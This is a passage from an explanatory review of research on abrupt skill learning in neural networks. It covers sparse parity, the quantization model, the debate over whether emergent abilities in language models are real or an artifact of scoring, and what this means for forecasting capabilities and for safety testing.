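- Skills grow 22 times more slowly than in the original model.
- Learning a skill takes 800 of its own examples. The original model needs only one, since it already contains the skill function.
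- Representing a skill takes four neurons.

They fitted these constants to networks trained on a single task, then used them unchanged to predict when the network would learn each of the five. The predictions were good, especially for when each skill began to appear during training. A Transformer also learned the skills at times that grew like j^(α+1), as the model predicts.

The predictions were less accurate in the details. Real networks took longer than predicted to learn a skill fully, because several neurons contribute to it and some of them learn slowly. As the dataset grew, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted, perhaps because the network treats a few examples of a rare task as noise. The number of neurons was the least reliable predictor, since small networks sometimes learned a rare skill instead of a more frequent one.

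### The missing search

The model's greatest simplification is that the skill functions are available from the start, whereas a real network has to search among 4,960 candidate sets for each task. The model's plateau comes only from multiplying two small weights, and neither n nor k appears in its equations.

The difficulty of the search enters the model only through the fitted constants, so the model can't predict how the 22 or the 800 would change with 100 input bits or parities of order 4. One calibration works for all five tasks because they have the same input length and order, which leaves frequency as the main difference between them. If the tasks had different orders, frequency alone would be a poor guide to which is learned first. Going from order 3 to order 4 on 32 bits should multiply the number of examples needed by about 32, if that number grows like n^(k−1). A task of order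 4 would then usually be learned later than a task of order 3 that was ten times as rare.

The control bits help too, because they guarantee that only one skill function is nonzero on any input. In a real network, the skills share neurons and could interfere with each other. The 2025 paper argues that the power law largely prevents interference, since the network has mostly finished learning one skill before it starts learning the next.

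### Many features that the network has to find

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, for a network that isn't given the features in advance. The target is a sum of many terms, each depending on a different direction in the input space. The directions are perpendicular, and term j has strength j^(−β). A two-layer network has to find the directions from fresh examples, using SGD on both layers at once.

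Each term is hard to find for a reason similar to the one that makes a parity hard to find, which is that the activation has no low-order components. The lowest order it contains, called the information exponent, plays the role of k. The number of examples needed grows like n^(information exponent − 1) times some power of the number of terms. The dependence on n has the same form as the n^(k−1) for a single parity.

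Ren and colleagues prove that the network makes almost no progress on a direction until shortly before a particular time, then learns it quickly. When the information exponent is 4, the squared alignment v between a neuron and its direction initially follows approximately

dv/dt = 8 · (strength of the term) · v²

This is the same kind of accelerating growth as in the disjoint-PolyNet. Once a neuron has learned a direction, that term no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting the other neurons. The time needed for term j grows like j^β, and learning it removes an amount of loss proportional to j^(−2β). If β is greater than ½, the total therefore falls like

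T^(−(2β−1)/β)

until the network runs out of neurons. At β = 0.8, the exponent is 0.75.

This is strong evidence that a smooth total loss curve can hide sudden learning even when the network has to search for every feature. However, the inputs are Gaussian rather than bits, and the number of terms can grow only as a small power of n. Every example also involves every term, so the order in which the network learns them depends on their strength rather than on how often they occur.

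### Are skills in language models separate units?

Language models have no control bits, so researchers have to infer the units. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similar their gradients were in a small language model, on the assumption that tokens with similar gradients rely on the same skill. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. According to the theory, group size should fall as a power of rank, with exponent −1.08, and they measured −1.24. This rough agreement is weak evidence, because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about −1.1 on multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4.

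Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. This could mean that most tokens depend on many units, but they acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

Some later papers assume the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to argue that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives each task a difficulty as well as a frequency, and uses this version to compare architectures.

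Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in its context. The drops in loss had similar shapes but happened at very different times. The researchers could closely reproduce how fast the total loss fell by giving every drop the same average shape and keeping only its timing. The drop came later, on average, for rare tokens and for tokens that can be predicted only from a long context.

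Wang and colleagues also used the timing to speed up training. They gave more weight to texts with many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell about 11% faster.

These results support the idea that a smooth total loss curve is the sum of many localized drops. They are weaker evidence for separate skills, because fitting one S-shaped curve per token finds one main drop even if several smaller improvements contributed to it. A token's frequency is also only a rough substitute for a skill's frequency, since predicting a common word can require rare knowledge.

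In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied skills more directly, using 91 simple tasks such as copying a word, translating it or converting it to capitals. They recorded when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models reached this threshold on the tasks in a similar order, even when trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The order was much less consistent when the threshold depended on each model's own best score.

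The researchers didn't test whether frequency explains the order in which skills appear, but they found signs that skills depend on each other. Some tasks combined simpler ones, such as translating a word and then reversing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. The quantization model treats skills as independent, so it doesn't explain this pattern.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added such dependencies to the parity dataset. With 64 independent parities of order 2, the network learned the more frequent tasks earlier (rank correlation −0.80 between frequency and learning time). They then built tasks that use NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, to combine a parity with the answer to another task.

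A partly correct answer to such a task lowers the loss, unlike a partly correct parity. If one input is 0, the output is 1 regardless of the other input, but if it is 1, the output depends on the other. A network that uses only one input can therefore lower its average loss from about 0.81 bits to half a bit, and one task's loss did pause near half a bit before dropping again.

Frequency could also change how the network learned a combined task. When combined tasks were only slightly more common than the tasks they built on, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently without building on the simpler ones. The learning order in these experiments therefore depended on both how often a task appeared and what the network had already learned.

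## What sparse parity does and does not show about abrupt capability gains

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of a language model as one that small models lack and large models have, so that extrapolating from the small models would not predict it. Barak and colleagues proposed sparse parity as a simple test case for such sudden gains. The argument from parity to large models runs as follows:

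1. Some abilities require several parts that a model has to learn together.
2. Learning only some of the parts brings no visible improvement.
3. The model still makes progress on them internally.
4. A flat score therefore doesn't show that a model is learning nothing, and an internal measurement could give warning before the score rises.

All four statements are true of sparse parity. It is much less clear whether they are true of language models, and many reported jumps have a simpler explanation.

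### Jumps created by the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that many benchmarks give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and errors on different tokens are independent. Then

probability that one token is right = e^(−loss per token)

probability that the whole answer is right = e^(−L × loss per token)

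In the table, L is 5 and the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. On a 100-question test, the smallest model has a 97% chance of getting none right, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

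Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported emergent arithmetic ability in these models. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. A larger test set showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

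They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores. For a more direct test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

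Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities of language models are products of the analysis. They say explicitly that their results don't rule out emergent abilities in these models.

### Why a smoother score doesn't help with parity

Switching from accuracy to loss does not reveal the progress on sparse parity. In the earlier disjoint-PolyNet example, chance variation hides the improvement in both the error and the loss for most of training. A larger test set would help in principle, but even three quarters of the way through training, reliably detecting the drop in error would take about ten million test examples.

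An all-or-nothing score hides gradual improvement in a model's outputs. On parity, the outputs themselves barely improve until late in training. Boaz Barak's 2023 Windows on Theory blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, treats the two cases as similar because in both, a different measurement shows a gradual rise instead of a jump. But for parity, that measurement requires access to the weights and knowledge of which ones matter.

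### Replies to the scoring critique

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth when scored differently, but argued that people often care about exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is a poor measure of whether the model can add. Wei also gave an example, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, in which the loss itself bends sharply as model size increases.

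The Windows on Theory post makes a related point with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Many real tasks are similar because they require a long series of correct steps. One could predict the sudden gain from the gradual improvement in each step, but often nobody knows how to break a task into steps before a model has solved it.

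*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted scores on 12 datasets against each model's pretraining loss, its average loss on that text. Scores improved smoothly from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of math word problems) they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

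For the exam questions, they repeated the analysis with the probability the model gave the correct option, which has no threshold, and again found no improvement until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On questions with four options, confident random guesses score 1.5 on average, while giving every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The smooth Brier curve in the LaMDA result might likewise partly reflect better-calibrated guessing.

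Du and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that some abilities start late even under a continuous score. But the scores bend upward at the threshold instead of jumping, so the effect is milder than the sudden drop on parity.

### Partial clues in ordinary text

All-or-nothing scoring hides partial success from researchers, but training can still use it. A language model that gets four digits of a sum right has a lower loss than one that gets three right, so gradient descent can learn the improvement. On parity, a partly correct set of bits doesn't lower the loss. A jump in a language model's ability could have the same cause only if partial success at the task also failed to lower the loss on the training text.

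That is probably rare. Text often includes the intermediate steps of a calculation, which make even high-order parities easy to learn, and a skill that forms part of one task is usually useful in others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a BIG-Bench task in which the model has to find a chess move that gives checkmate. Only large models could do it, but smaller models got steadily better at suggesting legal moves as their size increased.

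Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small Transformers on several simple artificial tasks and found that the models often learned an easy part of the task while the loss on the rest stayed high. In multi-digit addition, for example, the models first learned to predict the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1 in the format used.

A plateau is therefore not enough to show that a task resembles parity. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analyzed a task that has a plateau but requires no search for a hidden combination. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d numbers each, and the target depends only on the last vector. A simplified Transformer has to learn which position to attend to and how to convert that vector into the output.

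At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector gets a share of only 1/T. The output weights receive a weak signal from the start, but the attention scores receive none until the output weights have begun to align with the target. After that, each makes the other learn faster. The plateau lasts for a time of about

(T·√d / 2) · ln(ε·T·√d)

where ε is the fraction by which the loss has to fall for the plateau to count as over. With T = 512, d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling the sequence length makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long. For a parity of order 4, doubling the input length multiplies the learning time by something like 8 to 16. In experiments with ordinary two-layer Transformers, the plateau grew like T^0.80 and d^1.29.

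Repetition also shortens the plateau. In the simplified model, it is about B times shorter if the relevant vector appears B times in each sequence. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so it has this advantage over random bits.

### Training time and model size

The abrupt gain on sparse parity happens while a single network is training, whereas most reports of emergence compare finished models of different sizes. The two could still be connected if larger models get through a plateau sooner. In that case, small models may still be on the plateau when training ends while large ones are past it, and a plot of scores against model size would show a jump. Something similar happened in Edelman and colleagues' parity experiments, where wider networks were more likely to succeed within the allotted training time.

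Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found this pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models did not learn to do this within 143,000 steps, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

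In the example in a companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. Since this is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the jump. However, each test in the main analysis used a single prompt. The checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a change that took several hundred steps would still look instantaneous.

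Du and colleagues link size and training time more generally. In their experiments, models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more training. The comparison holds only for models trained on the same text with the same design, but it suggests that increasing size and training longer can often produce an ability in the same way.

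Some differences between model sizes also arise because the smaller model is too small for the task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained Transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Models with only one layer never succeeded, however wide they were. Such a model may be learning nothing useful during its plateau, in which case its flat score reflects a real lack of progress.

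### What changes inside a Transformer before the drop

The clearest evidence of hidden progress outside parity comes from Gopalani and Hu. In their main task, a Transformer with one layer and one attention head receives 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. To do this, it has to attend to the right pair of numbers for each output. It trains on fresh examples.

The share of attention on the correct positions rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

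They also intervened to test whether attention slows learning. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start made training much faster, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it much slower. When they started with the attention of a fully trained model and retrained only the later layers, there was no significant plateau. Starting with fully trained later layers instead did not remove the plateau.

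Computing this measure requires knowing the correct positions, just as measuring the relevant weights on parity requires knowing S. Gopalani and Hu also found two signs of the plateau that can be measured without knowing the answer. Early in training, the model repeated the same token in its outputs, and its internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. Both effects began to weaken before the loss fell sharply. They found the same effects early in the training of Pythia and of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, but didn't test whether the disappearance of these effects predicts any particular ability in those models.

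In larger models, the internal change is often sudden too. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how well its attention followed the grammatical links between words. This grammatical attention appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and scores on a grammar test rose shortly afterwards. A penalty that suppressed the attention pattern kept the model from acquiring the more complex grammatical abilities.

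This is good evidence that the model needs the internal structure, and the structure appeared before the ability. But the loss began to fall steeply at the same time as the structure appeared, so anyone watching the loss would have had the same warning. When Chen and colleagues compared models trained from different random seeds, those with more of this structure did not have better grammar, so the amount of structure is a poor guide to how capable a model will become.

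Baherwani and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the missing attention patterns were the main obstacle at that point. But the result doesn't show that the patterns had been forming gradually. In the paper's main example, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns between one checkpoint and the next.

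They also trained a small Transformer on a task made of sparse parities. The input is a string of 16 bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits. The total loss fell in steps, one for each output bit that the model learned. In the step they examined closely, two attention heads focused on the relevant bits just as the loss dropped. When they directed the attention to the relevant bits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

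This experiment connects parity to how Transformers learn, since both the parity task and the Pythia tasks required a few heads to pick out a few positions. It doesn't show that finding those positions is as hard in language tasks as in parity. It also gives weaker evidence of slow internal progress during the plateau than Gopalani and Hu's experiments do, though attention patterns can look uniform while the underlying weights are already changing.

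### Luck and model size

Random starting weights largely determine how long a network takes to learn a parity, and they can also determine whether a larger model acquires an ability at all. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 Transformers of each size on addition problems with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a general method.

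As the models grew, the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high once most runs succeeded. A researcher who trains only one model per size will usually get a result close to the most common one, and so may report a sudden gain in ability even though only the probability of success has changed.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring critique doesn't explain the clusters. The results also count against the idea that an ability appears at one size, because some models learned it at much smaller sizes than most others did.

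Training a large language model dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. In each of 80 runs, they reset the final attention layer and the output layer of a model with half a billion parameters, then retrained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

| Share of MMLU data | Results of the 80 runs |
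|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or higher |

With 10% MMLU data, a model three times as large consistently scored 25% or higher. The smaller model's two clusters also appeared in its loss. However, random guessing among four options gives 25%, and the models near 0% failed because they didn't answer in the required format. The clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a model relearned the format, which is a much simpler ability than answering exam questions.

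In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. Most six-layer models learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the other rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. A larger model can therefore learn the wrong rule completely. Parity differs because its uniformly random inputs leave no alternative rule to learn.

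### How predictable abilities are now

When Wei replied to the scoring critique, it was unclear whether smooth measures such as loss could predict all-or-nothing scores. Since then, forecasting has improved for many benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts accuracy directly from the computation used in training. Its evidence comes from 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters.

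Individual tasks can still behave very differently from the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or falls on others. The paper therefore trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula.

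A forecast can have a low average error and still miss a large jump on one task. Missing a 60-point jump on one of 66 tasks would add only 0.9 points to the average error.

Models from different developers are harder to compare. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews work showing that accuracy often follows simple power laws when researchers control the training conditions. But further training after the main run can bring out latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of computation can score very differently. Parity experiments don't test this effect, because a parity network has no second stage of training.

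*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that the choice of benchmark score can create false jumps, but it reports discontinuities in internal measures, which that choice can't explain.

### Forecasting and safety tests

The safety concern is that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without smaller models showing any sign of it. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggested that the scoring critique could perhaps put this concern "to bed". That goes further than the paper, which doesn't rule out real emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

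The practical advice from Schaeffer and colleagues is more modest and well supported. To forecast an ability, they say, researchers should use scores that give partial credit, or enough test questions to measure very low success rates. Zhao and colleagues add that forecasts should give both the probability that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform. Estimating these separately requires training more than one model at each size.

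Neither recommendation solves the problem raised in the Windows on Theory post, that a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will be able to do. Internal measures could help, but Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can usually construct them only after the ability has appeared. Baherwani and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern to compare a model's attention with.

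One alternative is to fine-tune a smaller model on the task in question. Zucchet and colleagues report that its performance afterwards can predict whether the ability will emerge in larger models. This doesn't require understanding the mechanism, but testers must still have thought of the task. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues argue in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025) that regulating the risks will require knowing what causes abilities to emerge.

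Barak and colleagues draw no safety conclusions from parity. They describe their setting as heavily idealized and leave open how much real tasks, such as processing language or writing programs, involve searches like parity's search for the relevant bits.
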